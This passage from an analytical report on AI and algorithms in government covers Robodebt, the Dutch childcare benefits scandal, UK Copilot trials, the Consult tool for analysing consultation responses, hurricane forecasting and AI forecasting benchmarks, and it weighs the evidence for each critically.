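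The programme could afford to pay roughly the poorest 29% of people in these areas, and the phone method missed about half of them. The alternatives available to the government, which were to pay everyone in selected districts or cantons, would have missed more. The phone method reduced these exclusion errors by 4% to 21%, depending on which areas the government used. The researchers also simulated methods based on a complete register of households, and the phone method made 9% to 35% more exclusion errors than those. Togo had no such register, and building one would have taken far longer than the emergency allowed.

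The comparison leaves out people who had no phone, or no voter card to sign up with, and whom no program could reach. It also covers only one emergency. If a government paid people based on their phone records every year, some would learn to look poor, perhaps by buying phone credit in smaller amounts. As in Dakar, the program was useful mainly because the official alternative was so weak. A state that already has good records of its citizens' incomes should normally use them.

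### Robodebt

Australia had good records but misused them between 2015 and 2019. People on unemployment and student benefits had to report their earnings every two weeks, because higher earnings reduced their payment for that period. The tax office held each person's earnings for the whole year. A scheme that became known as Robodebt divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported.

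Suppose a woman claimed benefits while out of work for the first half of a year, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the second half. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year puts A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those for which she truthfully reported no income, so she appears to have cheated. The system would send her a letter asking her to explain. If she never saw it, or couldn't find payslips from several years before, the system would calculate a debt from the average.

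Australian officials had used the same comparison for years as a reason to look into a case, and then asked employers for the details. Robodebt removed most of that work, treated the discrepancy itself as a debt, and passed the burden of proof to the recipients. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The risk score in Senegal also searched for discrepancies between two sets of records, but an inspector had to find the evasion, and the firm had thirty days to reply to the findings.

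When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis, and had collected about A$751 million of it. In July 2023 a royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission had heard from the mothers of young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

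In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that the law did not allow officials to calculate debts by averaging. The proposal that went to the cabinet the next year said that no change in the law was needed, and the commission found that it had misled ministers. The government then counted the expected savings in its budget, which made the scheme awkward to abandon. From 2017 members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, few other recipients knew of these rulings. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, which the department never had finalised.

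Australia's Robodebt scheme stopped in November 2019, almost five years after the first legal advice against it, when a test case in the Federal Court forced the government to defend its method in public. The government announced refunds in 2020 and agreed in 2025 to pay victims another A$475 million. The scheme involved no prediction, so a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented the harm. It used a simple calculation that a clerk could have done by hand, and it did so much damage because a computer could apply that calculation to hundreds of thousands of people.

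### The Dutch childcare benefits

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also paid parents an allowance for childcare, used a predictive algorithm to give each application for the allowance a risk score. The algorithm learned from earlier cases, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores but were not told why the scores were high. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

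The unfair checks ruined families because of the rule officials applied when they found something wrong. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid all of their share, or a form lacked a signature, the tax authority held that they had no right to any of the allowance. A mother who had received €10,000 towards her childcare and could document only €900 of her own €1,000 contribution would have to repay the full €10,000. Many parents had to repay several years of allowance at once. The authority often refused them a payment plan because it classed them as deliberate offenders.

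By 2025 the Dutch state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. It isn't clear how many of them the program had picked out. Some of the best-known cases began when investigators suspected a childminding agency and stopped payments to all its customers, about 300 families in one Eindhoven case.

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, blamed parliament, ministers, officials and the courts. Public anger over benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs in 2013 had led politicians to demand tougher enforcement, and the team that pursued fraud was expected to recover enough money to pay for itself. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven families in 2017. The same year, one of the tax authority's lawyers wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and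 parliament did not learn of it until 2020. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but efforts to compensate the families continued for years.

People in both countries could appeal. Australia's tribunal members identified the error, but their rulings changed only the cases in front of them, because the department did not treat a lost appeal as evidence about other cases. In the Netherlands, thousands of parents objected, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the same law had allowed officials to ask for a proportionate amount. Appeals therefore protect people only if judges may question the rule as well as the sum, and if the agency must reopen similar cases when it loses.

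## Language models at work in government offices

Since 2024 governments have also given many officials language models for office work such as drafting letters, summarising meetings and sorting correspondence. Most of the results they have published are about how much time the models save, as reported by officials or measured by timing their work with and without a model. An office that saves time may not answer more letters, and even if it does, its replies may be no wiser.

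### Twenty-six minutes a day

Microsoft's Copilot is a language model built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Between October and December 2024, 20,000 British officials in 12 organisations tried it. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

The time savings are users' own estimates, as nobody timed their work. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey that asked how much time Copilot saved them on a typical day, with options from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the middle of each range and counted the highest answer as 60 minutes. About 17% of respondents had noticed no clear saving.

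The survey's respondents were also keener on Copilot than other licence holders. In any month about a fifth of licence holders did not use it, but only 2% of respondents said they had never used it. If that fifth saved no time and the other licence holders saved as much as the users in the survey, the average saving falls to about 21 minutes. It would fall further if occasional users were less likely to reply than frequent ones.

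The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial and ran its own evaluation. It offered about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and gave the rest to staff chosen at random. For a week in November, 300 users kept a diary of each task they did with Copilot, recording how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the user had discarded Copilot's work or had done the task only because Copilot made it possible. This sensible correction cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on images into a loss of 0.5. Drafting documents still saved 1.3 hours.

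The department concluded that it had no robust evidence that the saved time had improved productivity. This seems to contradict the larger study, but the two agree closely on how much time was saved. Multiplying the corrected saving for each kind of task by the number of times people recorded that task gives roughly 610 hours for 300 people in a week, or about 25 minutes per person per working day. Without the corrections, the daily figure would be nearly an hour.

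The two studies differ on whether Copilot made users more productive. In the cross-government survey, most users thought it did. The business department also spoke to six colleagues without licences, who had noticed no improvement in the people who had them. Some users said they had spent the time they saved on more strategic work, while others had gone to training sessions or taken a walk at lunch. The department says that productivity was not a main aim of its evaluation and that it collected little data on it, so its findings do not rule out a gain.

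The department also timed a few people doing set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
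| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With eleven people spread over four tasks, one unusually good or bad performance could change the result for any task. Still, the diaries had credited Copilot with a useful time saving on data analysis, while the people the department timed were slower with it and made more mistakes. Copilot has improved since 2024, so the timings may be out of date, but diaries may still overstate savings on tasks where users cannot easily see the errors.

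A third study, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), added a comparison group, surveying 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without licences. After adjusting for grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This is the best designed of the three studies, but managers and colleagues had often chosen who got a licence, nobody had measured the staff beforehand, and both groups were describing their own work. It also left out job centre staff, who meet the public.

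A proper randomised trial would not have been hard. The business department had already drawn about 300 names at random, though only about 54 of its diaries came from that group. But all three departments lacked a record of how much their staff produced, such as the number of letters answered or the errors found in them. Policy work is hard to count, and Copilot also helped least with it. Policy staff told the Government Digital Service that Copilot did poorly when sources gave conflicting opinions.

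### From raw responses to themes

Officials can better measure how long a more specific task takes, such as analysing responses to a public consultation. British ministers often ask the public for comments before changing the law, and the government runs about 600 such consultations a year. Some attract more than 100,000 responses. Teams of officials or contractors read a sample, agree on a list of themes, and then record which themes each response raises.

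Consult, a tool built by the British government's Incubator for AI, sorts consultation responses by theme using a chain of instructions to a language model. DSIT, the science and technology department, published a description of it in May 2025. Suppose the consultation is about advertising unhealthy food, and someone writes that parents can decide for themselves but that the sugar content should be on the front of the packet. The model first rewrites the consultation's question with enough background to make sense on its own, then labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. Next it takes the responses in batches, grouped by label, and lists the themes in each batch. It merges the lists, removes duplicates and rewords the remaining themes so that they don't favour either side. "Freedom of choice" is one of the department's examples of a theme. Finally, the model goes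 back to every response and assigns it any number of themes, including none, with a reason for each. It would probably assign the response about parents and sugar to "freedom of choice" and "descriptive food labelling".

The merging matters most, because a concern lost at that stage has no theme to be sorted under. Later versions therefore pause there so that the officials responsible for the policy can see both the short list of themes and the longer list it came from, and add, split or rename themes. In the first live test, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as injections, the officials found this review slow and mentally demanding.

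The best-known use of Consult was in a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* says that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, or half a penny each, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. In other tests, reviewers typically took about 20 seconds per response. At that speed, the experts could have checked about 4,000 responses in 22 hours, so they must have checked a sample.

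The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, used Consult only for answers to the questionnaire. Its policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities one by one. The questionnaire answers also had limited influence. Among people who rejected the listed priorities for the water system and wrote in their own, the most common theme was nationalisation, at 19%. The government had excluded nationalisation from the Commission's terms of reference, so counting those answers faster would not have changed the outcome.

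Faster sorting does not shorten the whole job by as much. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the housing ministry, MHCLG, reports that a similar tool in a Cambridge pilot cut the analysis of responses about local planning from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. But MHCLG describes this stage as what planners must do before the deeper analysis can start. Hollerith's tabulator had a similar limitation, because clerks still had to punch the cards. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* estimates that Extract, a tool that turns planning documents into digital records, cuts the total time by about half, because it often makes a good draft quickly but staff have to correct it. Every planning authority in England could use Extract by June 2026.

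### How the government tested Consult

People disagree about which themes a response contains, so no answer key exists. The evaluators instead compared Consult with human reviewers, and the reviewers with each other. They used a score called F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found:

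F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reviewer finds themes A and C and Consult finds only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 2 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. A perfect match scores 1. The evaluators calculate F1 for each response and average the scores.

| Consultation | Responses whose themes reviewers left unchanged | Identical choices by two reviewers | F1, Consult and a reviewer | F1, two reviewers |
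|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 60% | 62% (earlier test) | 0.76 | 0.81 (earlier test) |
| Water industry | 64–69% | 55% | 0.79–0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 73% | 65% | 0.82 | 0.71 |

On this evidence, Consult agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. The government's announcement about the water review made the stronger claim that Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match a group, whereas each group had only one. The fair comparison is between 55% and the 64–69% in the table.

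A larger problem is that the reviewers saw Consult's answer first. They read each response on a screen with the suggested themes already ticked and changed them if they disagreed, so a tired reviewer could agree by doing nothing. In the published figures for the water review, one group left Consult's answer unchanged for 64% of responses and the other for 69%. Because 83% of responses were left unchanged by at least one group, both groups must have accepted Consult's answer for about 50%. The two groups gave identical answers for 55%, so they agreed with each other against Consult for only about 5%. Either Consult is very good at this task, or reviewers seldom change themes that are already ticked.

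DSIT describes an early test in which two policy advisers and Consult chose themes for 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior colleague decided the right answers. The advisers matched her on 70–73% of the themes and Consult on 62%, but the advisers took six hours and Consult took three minutes. The advisers also skipped responses or put labels in the wrong place about 2.5% of the time.

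The test on disability benefits was the largest, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 answers. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) found no sign that Consult treated disabled people's responses differently. But two reviewers were scored against each other in a first round, and Consult was scored in a second, after policy experts had commented on the list of themes. If their comments improved the list, Consult had an easier task than the reviewers. Results from a campaign website make this look likely. In the first round, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second round, it scored 0.86.

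The Department for Transport used a better method to test the tool it built with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* compared the tool's output with analyses by people who had not seen that output, and separately with the corrections people made in a live consultation. The department judged the tool accurate and expects it to save up to £4 million a year. Highways Magazine notes that these are "opportunity cost" savings, meaning staff time freed for other work, so the budget will not shrink by that amount.

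The Scottish test also bears on Berliner's worry that AI would miss the one letter that raises something new. Both Consult and the officials could mark a response as "Other" if it made a point missing from the list of themes. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Consult used the label 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. The difference somewhat exaggerates Consult's failure, because reviewers also used "Other" for generally negative comments and sometimes by mistake. They also later recognised most of the missing themes in Consult's own long list, so the model had identified those themes but dropped them when it shortened the list. In the later test on disability benefits, Consult had no "none of the above" option, which the reviewers chose for 4.5% of responses.

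Makinson and colleagues argue that small errors matter little because officials care about which themes are most common. The rankings stayed much the same after people checked the themes, but in the paper's example question, the two most common themes swapped places.

In 2025 the UK government said that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without checking every response. The reviewers in Scotland liked the idea but wanted more confidence in the results first. DSIT acknowledged legal concerns about ensuring that all responses are properly read and considered. The latest test of Consult in the incubator's list of publications up to June 2026 dates from September 2025. It covered only 800 responses, and officials still had to read them all to write their report. The promised saving of 75,000 days of work a year is still a projection.

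### Campaigns and machine-written responses

Of the 50,114 responses to the water review, 48,345 came through four campaigns run by pressure groups. This is not improper, since real people filled in the forms. But a count of themes in such a consultation mostly measures which groups have the longest mailing lists, and it may not measure even that if machines can write the responses too.

CiviClick, a software company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for campaigns, generated more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances in southern California, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the region's air quality board rejected the plan by seven votes to five in June 2025, after what its spokesperson called an unusually high number of comments.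 Of five supposed senders who answered a later inquiry, three said they knew nothing about the comments sent in their names. CiviClick denies sending anything without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were false, and nobody can tell whether the comments changed a vote.

Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, that a British tool already uses AI to write objections to planning applications. He suggests letting each citizen respond only once. Governments would then have to check who people are, which would discourage some people from responding. The limit also wouldn't stop thousands of real people from each sending an AI-written letter.

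An easier protection is for officials to stop treating a consultation as a vote. Twenty thousand copies of an argument are no stronger than one, so if officials weigh the arguments, the copies only take up their time, which Consult could save. The water commission partly did this by reporting two of the campaigns separately and reading the detailed evidence itself. Consult's dashboard shows officials how often each theme appears, which encourages them to count responses instead.

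### Choosing how a model reads

Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge University tested how much a model's results depend on the way officials use it. They used four methods to analyse 63 United Nations documents about AI (Leam 2026, *AI archetypes for policy analysis*). Five experts read the documents. A statistical program looked for words that tend to appear together. An analyst worked through the documents with a customised version of GPT-4, following written instructions. A script sent each document to the model automatically.

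All four methods found the same broad subjects, such as human rights and security. The experts also caught unstated assumptions in the documents that the models missed. The statistical program produced 14 rough topics with no supporting quotations. The analyst using GPT-4 got 713 detailed labels, each tied to a checkable quotation, and grouped them into 12 themes. The automatic script produced 57 overlapping themes because it treated each document separately. The researchers reduced them to nine by writing rules for which themes to combine.

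Whoever writes such rules decides which themes exist, even in a system that looks fully automatic. The same is true of the merging step in Consult. Turobov and Coyle conclude that choosing the method is a policy decision that a department's accountable officer should approve, rather than whoever signs the software contract. They recommend the version in which an analyst develops the themes by working with the model.

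The test used a model from 2024, and a current one would probably miss less. A better model would still leave open who writes the rules and whether confidential papers may go to a company's servers. The evidence for the claim is also weaker on broad conclusions than on details, because all four methods found the same main subjects. A minister who read only the headings would have learned much the same from each. The choice of method matters most for subjects that few documents mention.

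### Drafting rules and finding mistakes

Sorting responses is less risky than writing the law. In January 2026 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft its regulations, which cover areas such as aircraft and gas pipelines. The department had already drafted an aviation rule this way but had not yet published it. In a demonstration for staff, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the legal text. According to meeting notes, the department's top lawyer said that rules did not have to be perfect or even very good, and that "good enough" would do.

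The plan speeds up drafting, but drafting time may not be the main constraint. An American agency must publish its proposal, answer significant comments and give reasons that a court will accept. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, told Stokel-Walker that a judge could strike down a rule if the agency had skipped the required procedures. A draft produced in twenty minutes saves no time if the rule then fails in court. But agencies can spend months on a first draft, and a lawyer who checks every line may lose little by starting from a machine's version. Whether the plan helps depends on the department keeping enough lawyers who know the subject.

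In 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the cost-cutting project DOGE, wrote a program that used a language model to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts the government could drop. The code, which ProPublica obtained, gave the model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It had the model judge whether the department could do the work itself, but included no information about what the department's staff could do. The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The program marked more than 2,000 contracts for cancellation. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of these, including one for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research. Lavingia said he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its results. The department said that staff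 reviewed the contracts, and nobody outside it can tell which cancellations the program caused.

The model was already old and cheap at the time, and a newer one would read the price correctly. But no model could have worked out from the opening pages of a contract what the hospitals needed. As in Robodebt, officials treated a crude calculation as a finding. DOGE's tool for eliminating regulations had similar problems. The housing department used it on about a thousand sections of its rules, and an employee there told the Washington Post that it had misread the law in several places. In November 2025 the head of the federal personnel office said that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, and the order creating its temporary organisation let it run only until July 2026. But agencies kept some of its staff and methods, so the practice has not necessarily ended.

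AI has been more clearly useful for finding errors that people made. In Estonia, a member of the public used AI to build a program that looks for mistakes in legislation. It found that an error in a gambling law let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month, according to Stokel-Walker. The officials and members of parliament who handled the text had missed it. Kristen Michal, the prime minister, then suggested that parliament use AI to check its bills. As of February 2026, this was still only a suggestion.

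This is one of the few cases in which AI plausibly improved the law itself rather than just speeding up the work. It was an easy case, since nobody wanted the loophole and anyone shown the sentence could see what was wrong with it. False alarms also did little harm, because a lawyer can dismiss one in a few minutes. A single success doesn't show how many mistakes the program missed.

Ukraine's digital ministry has tested a system that reads government decrees and fills in a table showing whether the state, a particular business or one of the country's financial and industrial groups would gain. According to 24tv.ua's *Майбутнє без помилок* ("A future without mistakes"), it also rates the effect on citizens and on businesses as positive, neutral or negative. Oleksandr Borniakov, the acting minister, wants the prime minister and the speaker of parliament to see such a report before they approve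 any bill or cabinet decision. In the spring of 2026 the system was still being tested, and the ministry said that nobody could yet rely on it fully.

The table would address a real weakness, because a minister may not notice that a technical clause favours one company. The people who drafted it would know, but they could word the clause to get a better rating, as Farrell and Shalizi would expect. Publishing the reports would help more than sending them only to the prime minister, since a journalist or a rival company has more reason to follow up an awkward entry. Borniakov's other idea is to ask AI for a budget that delivers 2% growth, protects military spending and raises soldiers' pay. People would choose these aims and the model would work out the trade-offs needed to meet them, so most of the argument would probably be about the aims.

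### Announcements from the Emirates and Albania

The United Arab Emirates announced the boldest plans. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a new office that would use AI to link the country's laws with court rulings and public services, and to suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. That June the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026.

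The 70% was a forecast about speed, made before the system existed. The government can already pass laws quickly because the Emirates has no elected legislature able to block them. Where a slow process gives opponents time to find problems, speeding it up reduces that time, and the 70% doesn't account for this loss. The adviser was due to start in January, but that doesn't show whether it has ever changed a minister's mind.

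Albania went further in name by calling an AI system a minister. Diella, which means "sun", began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website, where it helps people obtain official documents. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a minister and said it would take over public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating the virtual minister, so a human being remained legally in charge. Rama later promised 83 more assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament, by the end of 2026.

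Rama has a point that a machine has no relatives who could profit from a contract. But people still have to write the tender's requirements, supply the documents and maintain the software. In December 2025 prosecutors placed the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest, on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case concerned the agency's own contracts, not Diella's decisions, and the suspects are entitled to a trial. If the suspicion is right, the people able to manipulate the virtual minister were the kind of corrupt officials it was supposed to replace.

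### From saved time to better decisions

None of these studies measured whether a government made better choices because of AI. That would require comparing how policies made with and without it turned out. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Laura Gilbert (2026), the Incubator for AI's former director, explains why this can take years, using the probation service reform that began in England and Wales in 2014 as an example. The justice ministry handed the supervision of lower-risk offenders to private companies and paid them partly by results, although figures on reoffending take two years to arrive and cannot show which company was responsible. The ministry forecast benefits of £10.4 billion, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million.

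It is not clear that more time would have helped, except perhaps to run the pilot that the ministry skipped. Probation staff had objected, and the people who understood the payments could have explained why they would fail. Gilbert thinks nobody asked the right questions of those who had to carry out the plan. Sometimes a minister or adviser arrives with a firm opinion, and nobody in the room has the standing or the incentive to correct it. She says she has more than once watched a few men who had been to the same school produce a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer.

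An AI tool that finished their document sooner would only have saved them time. One that listed the three strongest objections might have helped if the men had asked for the list. They could also have used Consult to learn what thousands of probation officers thought, but only if they had held a consultation and waited for the answers. In this respect the Copilot trials measured the wrong thing, because the officials who saved the 26 minutes have little say in decisions like these.

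## Experiments on AI forecasts and advice for officials

An official who saves 26 minutes a day may still give a minister bad advice, and governments rarely check afterwards whether advice was good. The US National Hurricane Center is an exception. Its staff compare every forecast with what the storm did, and after each season they publish their average errors next to those of the computer models they consulted. In 2025 they began using AI models as well, so readers can now compare AI with experienced officials at forecasting hurricanes.

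### Hurricane forecasts

A conventional weather model starts from measurements of temperature, humidity, pressure and wind, and solves the equations of physics to predict how they will change. This can take a supercomputer hours. AI models contain no such equations. Engineers train a neural network (a program that adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match a large set of examples) on decades of weather records, until it can predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state. The program then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, until the forecast covers a week or more.

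An AI model can produce a hurricane forecast in minutes, according to *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025). Forecasters can therefore run it many times with slightly different starting conditions and see how far the predicted paths spread. Google DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). But nobody can say quite why an AI model gets a forecast right, and Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that this makes forecasters a little uncomfortable. The older models are also still useful, because they helped produce the records from which the AI learns.

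In the 2025 Atlantic season the center's official forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 20 nautical miles (37 km) twelve hours ahead and 162 (300 km) five days ahead. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, the center's own review, also express these errors as skill:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses the movements of past storms and the current storm, but no data on the current weather. Two days ahead, the official forecasts achieved 72% skill, which means that if the baseline missed by 200 miles, the forecast would miss by 56. Only DeepMind's model did better, and only slightly and up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific it did best between two and five days ahead. The forecasters could see the AI's predictions when they wrote their own, so the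 comparison is between the AI and officials who had its help.

The gap widened in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. DeepMind's five-day predictions of a storm's path were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones. A 30% improvement would reduce the previous year's average error from 300 km to 210 km. Most of the evidence comes from the Pacific, because the Atlantic had only one hurricane all season, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026).

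Predicting a storm's strength is harder. DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts in 2026, and the European weather centre's AI model did worse than a guess based on past storms until its developers added a correction in August. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, attributes the difficulty to limited data, because storms strengthen over the open ocean, where there are few instruments, and satellites see only part of a storm's structure. Still, about three days before Hurricane Melissa devastated Jamaica in October 2025, DeepMind's model gave forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center unusual confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly, and it struck as a Category 5. Wallace Hogsett, the center's science and operations officer, warned against judging a model by one storm.

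The forecasters still decide which models to trust for a particular storm, how to blend them and how quickly to change the forecast. Models can swing back and forth every six hours, but a governor can't keep cancelling and reissuing an evacuation order. So the center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, and average error doesn't measure that steadiness. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's predicted path was more accurate on average but jumped about, while the official forecast moved gradually east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

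The center adopted AI with few of the difficulties that slowed other agencies. WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) quotes a weather agency Q&A in which Hogsett said that staff tested the models before relying on them, then spent a season learning how they behaved. The staff had long experience judging models, and each storm gave them new results within days. Nobody at the center had to defend an earlier policy when the AI's output conflicted with it. The people who order evacuations are in a different position, as was Valencia's committee, which already had a good forecast.

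### Scoring predictions about politics and the economy

A hurricane forecast is a point on a map, and its error is a distance. For a question such as whether two countries will go to war by June, a forecaster gives a probability, and one answer can't show whether it was a good one. An event with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. Researchers therefore collect many predictions and usually compare them with the Brier score:

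Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an analyst gives a 70% chance to each of ten events, and seven happen. She scores 0.09 on each of those seven and 0.49 on each of the other three, an average of 0.21. A colleague who called all ten certain would score 0 seven times and 1 three times, an average of 0.30, which is worse than saying 50% throughout. False confidence therefore worsens the score, while distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't improves it. If the analyst had put 90% on the seven events that happened and 10% on the rest, she would have averaged 0.01.

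### AI systems against skilled forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of how well AI systems predict future events. Some questions come from databases of economic and conflict statistics and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute compares the AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

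The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters still led in October 2025, scoring 0.081 against 0.101 for the best large language model (lower is better). The gap was modest, since always giving the correct answer a probability of 72% or 68% would earn about the same scores. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 it could no longer statistically distinguish the best systems (from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind) from the superforecasters.

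The superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024. They and the latest models answered entirely different questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for how hard each question was, as it explains in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the test compares improving models with a fixed human record.

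The market questions have a different problem, because ForecastBench tells forecasters the current market price, which is already a good prediction. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had done worse than the price they were shown, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. A program that copied the price would rank near the top. A good rank on those questions is therefore weak evidence of independent judgement, though the best systems may still be good forecasters.

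Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a cleaner comparison. It gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, and hides the professionals' answers so that the AI systems can't copy them. Its scores compare the probabilities that the teams gave to the actual outcomes. In the last column of the table, I assume a yes-or-no question on which the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% probability.

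| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Could the gap be chance? | Bots' probability when professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | Unlikely | 62.5% |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | Possibly | 64.0% |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | Unlikely | 58.6% |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | Unlikely | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | Yes | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Yes | 69.8% |

The summer result is from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the best ten. But in September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand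 dollars on his bot. The best AI systems now forecast events a few months away about as well as the best people do.

Earlier claims of this kind were less reliable because they came from tests on past events. If a model was trained on text from 2025, that text may include the result of a 2024 election. Stopping the model from searching recent news does not fully solve the problem, since search engines sometimes misdate articles. Telling it to ignore the answers in its training data doesn't work either. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which models told to do this scored very differently from models trained without the answers. Shulman's plan to train AI advisers on history has the same weakness, unless developers keep later information out of the training data entirely.

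Both human and AI forecasters have done badly at predicting AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, in the summer of 2026 the best of them gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which helps little with unprecedented events, when governments may most want advice.

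For ordinary questions, AI mainly changes the price of a forecast. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, a ministry could afford to get a forecast on every large contract it signs. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a forecasting company, has already worked for the British government.

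### The intelligence agencies' tournaments

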